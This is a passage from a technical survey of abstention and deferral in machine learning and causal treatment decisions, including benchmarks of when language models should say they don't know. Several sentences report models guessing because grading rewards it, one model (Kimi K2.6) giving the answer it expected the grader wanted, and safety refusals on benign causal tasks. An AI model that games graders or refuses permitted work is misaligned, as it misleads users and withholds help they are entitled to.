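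The study covers one disease and only two learned methods, and the test set held only about 300 images with glaucoma. It is reasonable evidence that a simple threshold is the better starting point when nobody has recorded the expert's decisions. Where such records exist, learned deferral may still do better. (Trials in which clinicians actually receive the deferred cases come up in a later section.)

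### Unequal effects on different groups

Abstaining can lower the average error while making the answers worse for some people. Jones and colleagues tested this on five image and text datasets in which networks tend to rely on misleading cues. In one, the task is to detect fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a network can learn to look for the tube. It then misses patients who have fluid but no tube, the ones still waiting for treatment. If the network is confident about these patients, abstaining on uncertain cases leaves those errors in place.

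Average accuracy rose in all five collections as the system answered fewer cases. For the group with the lowest accuracy, the results were worse:

- In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, answering only half the cases raised this group's accuracy from 65% to 75%. The next-lowest group went from 77% to 95%.
- In a task about hair colour in photographs of celebrities, the group's accuracy fell as the system abstained more.
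- In the other three, including the X-rays, it sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

The networks are old by now, but a theorem in the paper explains why the problem is general. Give each case a margin, equal to the model's confidence if its answer is right and minus its confidence if it is wrong. Suppose a group's margins follow a bell curve. Abstaining on cases with low confidence then raises the group's accuracy if it was above 50% to begin with, and lowers it if it was below. For example, take three groups whose margins average 1, 0.25 and −0.25, with a standard deviation of 1, and let the system answer when its confidence is at least 1:

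| Average margin | Accuracy on all cases | Share answered | Accuracy on cases answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 52% | 96% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 33% | 68% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 33% | 32% |

The first two groups both improve, but the gap between them widens, and the third group gets worse answers than before. A doctor who takes the deferred cases can help the third group overall, but never sees the errors the predictor makes confidently.

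Jones and colleagues found that a remedy has to start in training, before anyone sets a threshold for abstaining. They trained networks to do well on whichever group had the highest error, which made accuracy similar across groups when the networks answered every case. Abstaining then improved accuracy for every group. This training requires a group label for each person, but an analyst may not have those labels or know which groups matter.

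### Why language models guess

A language model can abstain on any question by replying "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models rarely do so because the usual tests reward guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". In terms of Chow's rule, abstaining then carries the same penalty as an error, so it never improves the expected score. A model that guesses an unknown birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring a point, and no chance if it abstains. If two models can answer the same questions correctly, the one that guesses on the rest will outscore the one that abstains, so developers who optimise for these scores will tend to produce models that guess.

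"Why Language Models Hallucinate" also proves that the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate text, leads to some false statements. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model fresh from this stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to abstain on those questions, which is why the grading matters.

One proposed remedy is to change how the main benchmarks are scored. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) shows how a penalty for wrong answers sets the threshold for answering. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses k points and abstaining scores 0, an answer with probability p of being right earns p − k(1 − p) on average. Answering therefore beats abstaining only when p is above k/(k + 1). With k = 4 the threshold is 0.8, the same as in Chow's rule with c = 0.2.

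*AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark of factual questions from the testing company Artificial Analysis, deducts one point for each wrong answer, so answering raises a model's expected score whenever its confidence is above 50%. At launch, the best models scored only slightly above 0 on a scale from −100 to 100. In late 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the top score on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, 67, even though the new version had dropped questions that had become too easy. It answered 79% of questions correctly, and its score implies that it got about 12% wrong. Of the 21% it failed to answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to more than half, and withheld an answer or gave only part of one on the rest. Gemini 4 Carbon gave a wrong answer to only 4% of the questions it failed to answer correctly, so the model with the most knowledge is not the one that abstains most reliably when it doesn't know the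 answer.

### Questions that nobody could answer

Some questions can't be answered from the information given. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 data sets containing more than 35,000 such questions. One example is how much medicine to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, when the dog's weight isn't stated. Others rest on false premises, concern events after the model's training, or are mathematics problems with necessary facts removed. Another language model judged whether each response abstained, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time on a sample.

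AbstentionBench tested 20 models from the generation of GPT-4o and o1, so its scores are out of date. Larger models abstained no better than smaller ones. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average, even on mathematics and science questions, which developers had specifically trained the models to answer. Letting models reason for longer raised their accuracy on answerable questions, but their abstention stayed the same or got worse. The reasoning often mentioned that information was missing, but the final answer didn't take this into account. Instructing models when to abstain helped but did not eliminate the problem.

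Newer models abstain more, but not necessarily on the right questions. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, then replaced the correct option with another wrong one. When the correct answer was present, abstention ranged from 0% to 63%, with the Gemini models at about 6%, the Claude models between 36% and 49%, and ChatGPT Astra the highest. Removing the correct answer raised abstention by an average of 5 percentage points. The increase was statistically significant for two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra, at about 11 points each.

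The differences between models thus reflect how readily they answer in general much more than whether an answer exists. This is a problem for the argument about grading. A penalty for errors can make a model more cautious overall, but that helps only if the model can identify which questions call for caution.

*ClinDet-Bench* (2026) uses incomplete medical cases to test whether models can tell when missing information could change a conclusion. Suppose a guideline says to admit patients with at least 3 risk points, and a missing test could add 0 or 1. A patient who already has 3 points needs admission whatever the result, but for a patient with 2 points, the decision depends on it. Models sometimes answered when the missing fact could change the conclusion, and sometimes abstained when it could not. To decide whether to abstain, a model has to check every possible value of the missing fact,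 including unlikely ones. With bounds on an effect, it similarly has to check whether the whole range favours one action.

*SILICA* (2026) uses small invented languages to check exactly when a model should abstain. In one example, 16 possible languages fit all the translations provided. One word means "fox" in all 16, so the model should answer a question about that word. The languages split eight to eight on another feature, so the model should abstain when asked about it.

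### Causal questions without an answer

A model should also abstain when a causal effect is not identified, but it can score well on causal questions without detecting this. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) deleted information needed to calculate the answers, such as the description of the causal graph, from an existing set of causal questions, and accuracy did not drop substantially. The models were evidently using shortcuts, so their correct answers are poor evidence that they had checked whether the effect was identified.

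Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026) set a more demanding test in *CausalDS*. They generate a structural causal model, simulate a table of data from it, and have a language model write a story that describes its graph. An AI agent then reads the story, analyses the data with code and answers a question. The instructions allow it to abstain, which is the correct answer when the effect is not identified. Standard algorithms use the hidden graph to determine which effects are identified, so the grading does not depend on anyone's opinion.

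Twelve models took two exams three times each. One exam had 100 tasks, in proportions based partly on published causal studies, and the other had 200 harder ones. The table shows how often a selection of the models made the right call, among tasks where they either should have abstained or did:

| Model | Realistic exam | Hard exam |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59% | 48% |
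| Claude Fable 5.1 | 52% | 84% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 48% | 83% |
| Kimi K3 | 34% | 49% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 29% | 35% |

The results for the realistic exam come from only about 16 tasks per run, and safety refusals affected Claude Fable 5.1's results on it. Leban and colleagues screened out stories that triggered refusals before building the hard exam. Even so, scores vary very widely between models, and at least one current model, GPT-6 Astra, can make this judgement almost perfectly. On the realistic exam, several other models answered nearly every identified question correctly but abstained on only about half of the unidentified ones.

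Of 796 false claims that an effect was identified, 502 involved an instrument, meaning a variable that influences the treatment and affects the outcome only through it. In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and irrigation increases soil erosion. Soil permeability, which nobody recorded, affects both irrigation and erosion. The question was which variables an analyst must not adjust for when estimating the average effect over all farms. The subsidy can at most be used to estimate the effect on farms that irrigate because of it. The data cannot determine the average effect without further assumptions, so the correct answer was that it is not identified. Claude Opus 4.8 treated it as identified by assuming a linear relationship that was not in the story. Kimi K2.6 distinguished the two effects but still treated the average effect as identified, because it guessed that the grader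 would expect this. Kalai and colleagues would predict this behaviour from a model trained on ordinary exams.

Models often made the opposite mistake, abstaining when a hidden factor affected both treatment and outcome but the effect could still be identified from the data. This can happen if the treatment works entirely through a recorded intermediate step that the hidden factor does not directly influence. The analyst can then estimate the effect of the treatment on that step and of that step on the outcome, and combine them. On the 30 hard tasks with this structure, the average pass rate was only 41%, largely because models detected the hidden factor and abstained.

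The errors almost never came from misreading the story, since models got the causal graph wrong in only 3 of 10,800 graded tasks. A sensible design would therefore have the language model write down the graph and a standard identification algorithm check whether the data determine the effect. This would work only where the description states the graph, as these stories do. It also would not correct the models' uncertainty estimates. Even when the data did determine the effect, many models' 95% intervals missed the true value too often, usually because they were too narrow.

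## Deferring treatment decisions to an expert

In the glaucoma study, every photograph had a correct answer, so Wundram and Baumgartner could count each method's errors. Treatment records contain no such answer, because the loss from choosing the wrong treatment depends on what would have happened under a treatment the patient didn't receive. A causal model has to estimate that outcome, and it may be the same model whose reliability is in doubt.

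The value of deferring is often easier to measure. If doctors will treat new patients as they treated similar patients in the records, the expected outcome after deferring is the average recorded outcome, E[Y | x]. In the earlier bounds example, doctors treated half of the patients, and 80% of the treated and 50% of the untreated recovered. Deferring therefore gives 65% recovery, however strong the hidden confounding is. Treating everyone would give between 70% and 85% if Γ is 2, and between 60% and 87% if Γ is 3.

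Gutman and colleagues estimate the value of a whole policy using recorded outcomes for the patients it defers to the expert and causal estimates for the rest.

### What the doctor saw

Medical records are often confounded because clinicians acted on something they noticed but didn't write down. If clinicians can still notice it in the next patient, deferring to them lets the decision use information that the records lack. Ghoummaid and Shalit base their method in *When to Act and When to Ask* (2024) on this argument.

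The earlier drug example shows how much the missing information can matter. If the hospital does not record the symptom that guides its doctors, a model estimates that the drug raises survival by 42 points and recommends it for everyone.

| Policy | Survival |
|---|---|
| Everyone gets the drug, as the model recommends | 25% |
| Nobody gets the drug | 40% |
| Doctors decide, as in the records | 44% |

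No rule based on the records alone could match the doctors here, because the records don't distinguish the patients the drug helps.

Now suppose the doctors misunderstand the symptom and give the drug to 10% of the patients who have it and 90% of those who don't, the reverse of their habits in the original example. Only 21% of patients survive. A model trained on these records would estimate that the drug lowers survival by 55 points. The true figure is 15 points, but the model would still be right to recommend withholding the drug, which would raise survival to 40%. The symptom influences treatment as strongly as before, so hidden confounding is evidence that clinicians act on something unrecorded, but not necessarily that they act on it well. The unrecorded factor could also be the patient's insurance or the clinician's prejudice.

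A randomized trial can help tell these situations apart. In an earlier example, a trial found that 70% of patients recovered with treatment and 40% without, while records showed that 80% recovered when doctors chose. If the trial and the records cover the same kind of patients, those doctors must know something useful. If only 60% had recovered when doctors chose, treating everyone would have been better than deferring to them.

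Even good past decisions are a reason to defer only if the person who receives the case can do as well. Doctors leave, and guidelines change. A specialist who reads the same electronic record in another building may see no more than the model does. (How people perform on the cases a system hands them is the subject of a later section.)

Another option is to ask the doctor which treatment they intend to give and use the answer as an input to the system. Ghoummaid and Shalit cite work by Stensrud and colleagues in which using the expert's choice this way can improve on any policy that uses only the recorded features. With the doctors who misread the symptom, the system could do the opposite of what they intended, and 44% of patients would survive. To learn such a policy safely, a hospital could run a trial that records each doctor's intention before randomly assigning the treatment.

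### Deferring when the interval contains zero

The simplest rule uses an interval for the conditional effect. It recommends treatment if the whole interval is above zero, recommends against it if the whole interval is below zero, and otherwise defers.

Jesson and colleagues tested this on the infant-health data in their 2021 paper. They used one factor to generate the simulated outcomes but hid it from the models. They then found each child's tipping point for Γ, deferred the children with the lowest values first, and measured the share of wrong recommendations among the rest.

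Deferring cases based only on disagreement between networks, which reflects unfamiliar children and missing overlap, moderately reduced the error rate as more cases were deferred. Deferring based only on hidden confounding also reduced it. Intervals that combined all these sources of uncertainty did best. An older kernel method, which accounted only for hidden confounding, did poorly with so many features.

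Oprescu and colleagues repeated the experiment with the B-Learner, training a single model of each kind instead of an ensemble. The version with random forests made fewer wrong recommendations than the kernel method. The version with neural networks did about as well as Jesson and colleagues' networks, and both did better than the other methods. The B-Learner's sharper bounds gave no clear advantage over Jesson and colleagues' method when both used the same kind of network, perhaps because the score at a given deferral rate depends only on the order in which a method defers the children. If all the intervals were too wide, the method would make no extra errors in this test, but the rule itself would send too many cases to the doctor.

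The two experiments show that the rule picks out recommendations that are likely to be wrong. Because neither experiment included a doctor, they don't show that anyone would have made better decisions in those cases.

The rule can also fall back on a fixed default. Jesson and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits that stood in for patients, with no treatment as the default and outcomes scored so that lower was better. The best possible policy averaged −1.41. With Γ set correctly, theirs averaged −1.40, −1.40 and −1.38 at three increasing levels of hidden confounding.

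Gutman and colleagues add a check for overlap. Their combined rule defers if

- the estimated propensity is below a lower limit or above an upper one, or
- the interval for the effect, allowing for both sampling uncertainty and hidden confounding, contains zero.

For the heart-failure patients, the propensity limits were 0.21 and 0.9. The overlap check is a useful safeguard because models' predictions can agree where there is no data. Gutman and colleagues also argue that doctors rarely need advice on patients they nearly always treat the same way.

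That second argument is weaker, because experts can consistently choose the wrong treatment. In Park and Lee's clinic, the oldest fifth of patients all got treatment 0 and none recovered, although Park and Lee's numbers imply that half would have recovered with treatment 1. If the model deferred such patients to the clinic's experts, they would keep getting treatment 0.

Gutman and colleagues suggest trying several settings for both kinds of uncertainty to see how each changes the deferral rate and the estimated outcomes. They see no need for 95% intervals if a lower level would avoid many deferrals. They also recommend checking which patients' decisions are deferred, in case the system serves vulnerable groups worse than others.

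### Why zero is the wrong test

An interval that contains zero leaves open whether treating everyone of this kind is better than treating no one. The decision to defer needs a different comparison, between the model's best action and what the doctor would do. Patients whom the doctor would treat get the treatment either way, so

(recovery if everyone is treated) − (recovery after deferring) = (share the doctor leaves untreated) × (average effect on those patients).

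The two comparisons can disagree. In the trial example, the average effect is known to be +30 points, so the interval excludes zero and the rule recommends treatment. Yet 70% of patients recover if everyone is treated and 80% recover if the doctors choose, because the doctors leave half the patients untreated and treatment would lower those patients' recovery rate by 20 points.

The rule can also defer when acting is better. In the worked case with Γ = 3, the effect lies between −7 and +53 points, so the rule defers. Treating everyone gives at least 60% recovery and deferring gives 65%. If the doctor's time is so scarce that asking is as bad as losing 6 points of recovery, deferring is equivalent to 59% recovery, and treating is better for every effect in the interval. Even if asking had no downside, the result of treating instead of deferring could range from losing 5 points to gaining 22,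 and always deferring gives up the possible gain.

Whether to defer also depends on why the model is uncertain. If the interval is wide because such patients are rare, the doctor may have seen too few of them to judge better than the model. The doctor has an advantage when the interval is wide because the model's data lacks something the doctor can see at the bedside.

*Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (2021) makes the comparison with the expert directly, for patients who need a series of decisions. It defers when

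P(V_model < V_expert − c)

exceeds a chosen cutoff. V_model and V_expert are the expected results if the model or the expert decides now, and c is the cost of asking. If the model decides now, the system can still defer at the next step, so the rule compares handing over now with waiting. It can therefore call the expert before the patient reaches a state that is hard to reverse. The probability is only as good as the model of what the expert would achieve.

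### Abstaining where good policies disagree

Another approach avoids estimating the effect for each patient. Gutman and colleagues tried a simple version that makes a recommendation only when all their models agree. In their simulation, where lower scores are better, this consensus policy scored −0.44, compared with −0.08 for the doctors and −0.52 for the best possible policy. The best single model scored −0.45 and the worst −0.33, so requiring agreement gave some protection against choosing a bad model. But averaging the models' predictions did just as well without deferring any decisions.

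Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning with Abstention*, develop this idea with a guarantee. The analyst starts with a class of allowed policies, such as all decision trees with three levels, and then:

1. splits the data in half, and finds the policy with the best estimated outcome on the first half, weighting each patient by the inverse of the probability of the treatment they received;
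2. keeps every policy whose estimated outcome is close enough to the best that the difference could be due to chance;
3. changes each of these policies so that it abstains wherever it disagrees with the best one;
4. chooses the changed policy that does best on the second half, where abstaining earns the average of the patient's two outcomes plus a bonus p.

Suppose the best policy treats everyone under 70, and another policy that treats everyone under 75 does almost as well. The changed policy treats patients under 70, does not treat those 75 or older, and abstains on those in between.

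The guarantee concerns regret, the difference between the average outcome under the best policy in the class and the outcome credited to the learned policy. Without abstention, regret generally falls as 1/√n, where n is the number of patients. With the bonus, it falls as 1/n, apart from a logarithmic factor.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a rival policy is better than the leading one by Δ on average, and they disagree on a share q of patients. Only those patients affect the comparison, so its sampling error is about √(q/n), and the analyst is likely to miss the rival's advantage only if Δ is no larger than about that. An analyst who has to pick one policy can lose all of Δ, which is about 1/√n when q is large. Abstaining on the disputed patients instead earns the average of the two policies plus p for each of them, so the loss is

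Δ/2 − pq ≤ ½√(q/n) − pq.

The loss is small when q is small, and the bonus outweighs it when q is large. The worst case is q = 1/(16p²n), where the loss is 1/(16pn). With 10,000 patients and p = 0.02, this is about 0.0003, whereas 1/√n is 0.01. The full theorem has larger constants, and its bound also grows with the complexity of the policy class and with 1/κ², where κ is the lowest propensity allowed for either treatment.

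The faster rate depends on the bonus for abstaining. Sawarni and colleagues prove that the guarantee returns to 1/√n if abstaining is worth no more than tossing a coin between the treatments. In the drug example, a coin toss would give 32.5% survival and the doctors achieve 44%, so the bonus for deferring to them is about 12 points. With the doctors who misread the symptom, the bonus would be about −12 points.

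The method also assumes no hidden confounding. Under that assumption, a doctor who treats as in the records beats a coin toss by only (e(x) − ½)τ(x), where e(x) is the propensity and τ(x) is the conditional effect. This advantage is close to zero for patients with small effects, for whom good policies are also hardest to tell apart. A substantial bonus must therefore come from information that did not influence treatment in the data. The method is best suited to data from a randomized trial, because randomization removes the confounding and the doctor who later receives the deferred cases can still use what they see.

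With ordinary records, the method abstains only because of sampling uncertainty. Given 100,000 patients from the drug example with the symptom unrecorded, it would recommend the drug for everyone without abstaining. An extension for unknown propensities corrects for errors in estimating them, but still assumes that all confounders are recorded.

### Learning to defer under hidden confounding

Mozannar and Sontag's method, described earlier, learns when to defer from cases with correct answers. Ghoummaid and Shalit adapt it to treatment by replacing the answers with costs calculated from bounds. Let Y⁺(x, a) and Y⁻(x, a) be the highest and lowest average outcomes under action a that a given Γ allows. The cost of action a is

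Y⁺(x, 1 − a) − Y⁻(x, a),

which is the most that patients could lose on average by getting a instead of the alternative. For a recorded patient who got action a and had outcome y, the cost of deferring is

Y⁻(x, 1 − a) − y in the conservative version, and Y⁺(x, 1 − a) − y in the optimistic one.

Deferring looks cheap when the doctor's choice turned out better than the alternative could have. The B-Learner supplies the bounds, and a network learns to choose whichever of treating, not treating and deferring has the lowest average cost for similar patients. In the worked case, the average costs are:

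| Γ | Treat | Don't treat | Defer, conservative | Defer, optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.08 | 0.48 | −0.11 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.53 | −0.18 | 0.12 |

The optimistic version treats at all three values of Γ, including Γ = 3, where the interval contains zero. The conservative version defers at 2 and 3. Deferring at Γ = 2 is a mistake, because treating gives at least 70% recovery and deferring gives 65%. The conservative version makes this mistake because it evaluates treatment by its worst case but compares the doctor with the worst case for the alternative. Ghoummaid and Shalit recommend choosing the version that suits the application, and note that Γ can also be tuned to reach a desired deferral rate. If Γ is tuned this way, it no longer represents a judgement about how strong the confounding is.

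In Ghoummaid and Shalit's experiments with synthetic and partly synthetic data, the learned system did better than the experts alone, models that never defer, and an earlier method by Gao and Yin, which assigns no separate costs to acting and deferring. Gao and Yin's method looks for the policy with the smallest estimated worst-case loss across all the propensities a given limit allows. It weights patients by the inverse of their propensity, so one patient with a propensity of 0.02 counts as much as 25 with a propensity of 0.5, and the result can depend heavily on a few patients. Ghoummaid and Shalit add that it learns only from patients whose recorded treatment largely agrees with the proposed policy. However, it can learn to route cases among several particular experts.

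*A Causal Target for Learning to Defer Under Hidden Confounding* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) criticises the costs in Ghoummaid and Shalit's method because these costs depend on each patient's actual outcome, which is noisy. In the worked case with Γ = 2, the conservative cost of deferring is −0.63 for a treated patient who recovered and +0.38 for one who did not, although the doctor made the same choice for both. The noise averages out in large data sets but can mislead a network trained on a small one.

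Their own method does not use costs. It calculates target probabilities for treating, not treating and deferring, and trains a network to match them. The more the ranges of possible outcomes under the two actions overlap, the higher the target probability of deferring. The method divides the remaining probability between the two actions according to the estimated effect, and more evenly when the ranges are wide. In the worked case, the ranges do not overlap at Γ = 2. At Γ = 3, they are 60% to 87% with treatment and 33% to 67% without. If overlap means the shared length divided by the total length, it is about 13%, so most of the target probability would still go to the two actions rather than to deferring.

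The two ranges overlap whenever the interval for the effect contains zero, so this is a version of the simple rule graded by how much they overlap. But removing the recorded outcomes from the penalty for deferring also removes the direct evidence of how well the doctor did, so the target would be the same for a skilled doctor and a poor one whenever the bounds were the same. Li and colleagues report that their method produced better outcomes and deferral decisions than existing methods on synthetic and partly synthetic data.

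Both papers assume that the expert who receives a deferred case will do what the expert in the data did, so their results don't measure a new doctor's decisions. The comparisons also rely on simulated outcomes, in which the researchers decide how much the expert knows. These comparisons show that the methods can use an expert's hidden knowledge when it exists, but not how often real clinicians have it.

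### Deferring a fixed share of patients

A clinic may have time to review only a tenth of its patients. *Treatment Responder Classification with Abstention* (2026) presents a method that learns which patients to leave for further investigation under such a limit. The method classifies the others as responders, who benefit from the treatment, or non-responders.

The method uses the average risk of misclassification among the riskiest share of patients, called the conditional value at risk. If the average risk is 20% over all patients and 45% in the riskiest tenth, abstaining on that tenth lowers the average risk for the others to (0.20 − 0.1 × 0.45)/0.9, or about 17%. The basic version assumes that the treatment harms nobody and that there is no hidden confounding. An extension allows for violations of both assumptions.

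Classifying responders is a different task from choosing treatments. If the treatment harms nobody, the probability that a patient is a responder equals the conditional effect. When both kinds of misclassification are equally bad, the riskiest patients to classify are those with a probability near 50%. Yet treating them would raise their chance of recovery by about 50 percentage points and make none of them worse. Investigating them further makes sense if the treatment is scarce or expensive, because giving it to someone who does not need it is then a real loss. If it is cheap and safe, the clinic should treat them without further investigation.

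## Whether more data would settle the decision

An analyst who can't choose between treating and not treating may be able to collect more data instead of deferring. The value of that data depends on how likely it is to change the decision and how much better the new decision would be.

### What perfect knowledge would be worth

Let τ be a treatment's average effect on the chance of recovery. With no further data, the best choice is to treat if the expected effect is positive, which gains max(0, E[τ]) per person compared with treating nobody. Someone who knew τ would treat only if it was positive, and would gain E[max(0, τ)] on average. The difference is the expected value of perfect information:

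E[max(0, τ)] − max(0, E[τ]).

Suppose the analyst's beliefs about τ follow a bell curve with mean 0.02 and standard deviation 0.05. Treating is the better bet, but there is a 34% chance that it does harm on average. For a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ,

E[max(0, τ)] = μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area to its left. Here that is 0.02 × 0.655 + 0.05 × 0.368 = 0.0315. Subtracting 0.02 leaves 0.0115 recoveries per person, or 115 for every 10,000 people the decision affects. This is a cap on what any study could be worth, because imperfect information can't be worth more than perfect information, as *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (2025) points out.

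*Blind Targeting* (2025), on choosing which customers to target, shows that for a given standard deviation, the value of more information is highest when the expected effect is zero. In the example, that value would be 199 recoveries per 10,000 people if the expected effect were 0, but only 4 if it were 0.10, because the analyst would then almost certainly choose to treat regardless of what the study found.

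### What a real study would be worth

For a study that would produce data Y, Benetti, Baio and Heath (2026), in *Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information for Observational Studies*, give the general formula

E[max over actions of E(benefit | Y)] − max over actions of E(benefit).

Suppose a trial in the example treats half its patients, and about half of all patients recover. A trial of 200 patients would add an expected 42 recoveries per 10,000 future patients, and a trial of 1,000 would add 87. But each untreated patient in the trial means an expected loss of 0.02 recoveries. For a hospital that expects 1,000 future patients, the small trial gains about 4 recoveries and loses 2, while the large one gains about 9 and loses 10.

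Ordinary records are cheaper than a trial but contain less information per patient. Benetti and colleagues simulated records in which age influenced who got treated, and corrected for this by weighting each patient by the inverse of their propensity. In one model, it took about 180 records to match a trial of 100 patients. In another, it took about 2,250 to match a trial of 1,000, though a standard formula gave only 1,792. These figures apply when the analyst has recorded the confounders and can correct for them.

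With hidden confounding, it may be that no number of records can match the trial. Suppose that in the example sampling error contributes a standard deviation of 0.03 and possible hidden confounding contributes 0.04, for a combined standard deviation of 0.05. Unlimited records would remove only the sampling error and would be worth about 45 recoveries per 10,000 patients, hardly more than the trial of 200.

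### Telling the two kinds of doubt apart

The last calculation needs a probability for each possible amount of hidden confounding, which the records can't supply. Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Causal Decision Making via Effect Bound Decomposition*, work with ranges instead. Their method is to:

1. collect all the probability distributions of the recorded variables that are compatible with the sample, so that the true one is among them with a chosen probability, such as 95%;
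2. for each distribution, find the lowest and highest effect that any structural causal model with the given graph could produce;
3. find the inner range, which contains the effects that lie in every one of these ranges, and the outer range, which runs from the lowest effect in any of them to the highest.

Unlimited records would reveal only the true distribution. If that distribution is in the set, its range contains the whole inner range. So with 95% probability, more data of the same kind could not rule out any value in the inner range. It might rule out values that are only in the outer range.

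In the earlier hospital example, the bounds without any assumptions about confounding ran from −0.32 to 0.68. The 0.32 is the share of patients who either failed to recover with treatment or recovered without it, and a sample of 1,000 patients would give that share a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. If the share is 0.35, the bounds run from −0.35 to 0.65, and if it is 0.29, they run from −0.29 to 0.71. All the ranges compatible with the sample contain the inner range, −0.29 to 0.65, and lie within the outer range, −0.35 to 0.71. As the sample grows, the inner range widens and the outer range shrinks until both reach −0.32 to 0.68.

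The analyst then follows this rule:

- If the outer range lies entirely on one side of zero, decide.
- If the inner range extends to both sides of zero, record new variables.
- Otherwise, collect more samples.

The analyst at the hospital should record new variables. If a limit on confounding had narrowed the inner range to between 0.17 and 0.38 and the outer range to between −0.03 and 0.58, more samples might have settled the choice.

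Rahman and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with a hidden confounder. With 1,000 samples, the inner range was −0.26 to 0.56, which included zero, so more samples would not help. They added an instrument (a variable that affects the outcome only through the action), and the inner range became 0.02 to 0.44. Under their rule, they could then have collected more samples, but they added a second instrument first. With both instruments and 10,000 samples, the whole outer range was above zero at 90% confidence, which settled the choice.

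They also used 92,000 family records to study how having a third child affects whether mothers work. Without an instrument, the inner range for the effect was −0.57 to 0.36. The instrument was whether the first two children were the same sex, since parents in that case more often have a third. With the instrument and only 2,000 records, the inner range was −0.33 to 0.22.

This comparison overstates how much the instrument helps, because a smaller sample also makes the inner range narrower. With 1,000 records both times, the inner range for the probability that a mother would work if she had more than two children was 0.20 to 0.87 without the instrument and 0.32 to 0.77 with it. The instrument helped, but the range for the effect still included zero. That range is just as compatible with a positive effect as with a negative one, although Rahman and colleagues read their result as suggesting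 a negative effect, in line with an earlier estimate of −0.12 by Angrist and Evans.

The method requires discrete variables and assumes the causal graph is known. If the graph leaves out a hidden common cause, the analyst may treat an unidentified effect as identified and keep collecting samples that can't help. The search is also approximate, since Rahman and colleagues tried about 100 distributions in each experiment and used neural networks to find the range for each one. Missing some distributions makes the inner range too wide, so the analyst may give up on more samples too soon. It also makes the outer range too narrow, so the analyst may make a decision too soon. The method's cautious confidence intervals have the opposite effect and can delay the advice to record new variables.

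The rule also ignores how much is at stake. An inner range of −0.01 to 0.60 leads to the same advice as one of −0.30 to 0.30, although treating everyone is unlikely to do much harm in the first case.

### Choosing which outcomes to measure

Sometimes a hospital knows which treatment each patient received but has to pay for a biopsy or scan to learn the outcome. It then has to choose which patients to follow up. Jesson, Tigas and colleagues (2021) explain in *Causal-BALD* why it wastes money to choose those for whom different versions of a model disagree most about the treatment's effect, although this is an obvious choice.

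Consider Patient B from the earlier table, whose effect had a variance of about 400, nearly all of it from the outcome with treatment. If B went untreated, a biopsy would reveal only the outcome that the versions already agree on. Causal-BALD therefore scores a patient by

(variance of the outcome under the treatment received) × (variance of the effect) ÷ (variance of the outcome under the other treatment).

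B's score is 0.5 × 400/380, or about 0.5. Suppose another patient, who was treated, resembles many untreated patients with known outcomes but few treated ones. If the variances are 100 with treatment, 4 without it and 104 for the effect, the score is 100 × 104/4 = 2,600. Measuring this patient's outcome provides a treated result to compare with the untreated ones. In tests on simulated data, infant-health data and handwritten digits, the method gave more accurate effect estimates than selecting at random or by propensity.

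*Causal-EPIG* (Gao, Fawkes and Sejdinovic, 2025) scores each measurement by how much it would reveal about effects in the population where the model will be used. If the measured outcome and a future patient's effect are jointly normal with correlation r, the information gained is −½ ln(1 − r²). A correlation of 0.6 gives 0.22 and a correlation of 0.1 gives only 0.005, so measurements on patients unlike the future ones add little information. The method usually beat random selection and most alternatives. A version that targeted the effect alone did best on simulated data, but a version that targeted both potential outcomes also did well on data adapted from infant-health and HIV trials.

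Wen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Treatment Effect Estimation via Active Learning*, use a simpler approach that needs no model of uncertainty. They choose patients who are close to many others in both treatment groups. On handwritten digits, ignoring closeness to the other group raised the final error from 1.68 to 2.21. Ignoring it made no difference on birth records where the two groups already overlapped heavily. They found that existing methods designed for treatment effects did not consistently beat general methods for choosing training data, so a hospital should compare several methods before paying for biopsies.

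All three methods assume no hidden confounding. They also can't create overlap, because they only reveal the results of treatments doctors have already chosen.

### Choosing whom to randomize

If the analyst can assign treatments, the patients who would otherwise be avoided are the ones to seek out. In *Budgeted Active Experimentation for Treatment Effect Estimation from Observational and Randomized Data*, Gao, Su and colleagues (2026) use old records to decide whom to include in a randomized experiment. They favour people for whom models disagree about the effect, the records contain few similar cases, or the propensity is close to 0 or 1.

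A test of this at a ride-hailing company measured how a free upgrade affected whether passengers completed their orders. One of three models ranked customers by the size of that effect about as well with 100,000 chosen orders as with 500,000 random ones. The results for the other two models were less clear.

Careful selection can't replace sample size altogether. The paper proves that if there are d kinds of customer with unrelated effects and B experimental cases, the error can't in general fall faster than √(d/B). Halving the error takes about four times as many cases, however well the analyst chooses them. The paper also proves that for a linear method that estimates effects from randomized outcomes alone, hidden confounding in the old records can't bias the estimates. The networks in the ride-hailing test also trained on the old records, so this proof doesn't cover them.

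### Experiments that separate rival graphs

When the doubt is about the causal graph, an experiment can separate graphs that ordinary records cannot. Take the three graphs from earlier that imply the same independences, and suppose each has a probability of one third:

| Variable randomized | A→B→C | C→B→A | A←B→C | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B and C change | No change | No change | 0.92 bits |
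| B | C changes | A changes | A and C change | 1.58 bits |
| C | No change | A and B change | No change | 0.92 bits |

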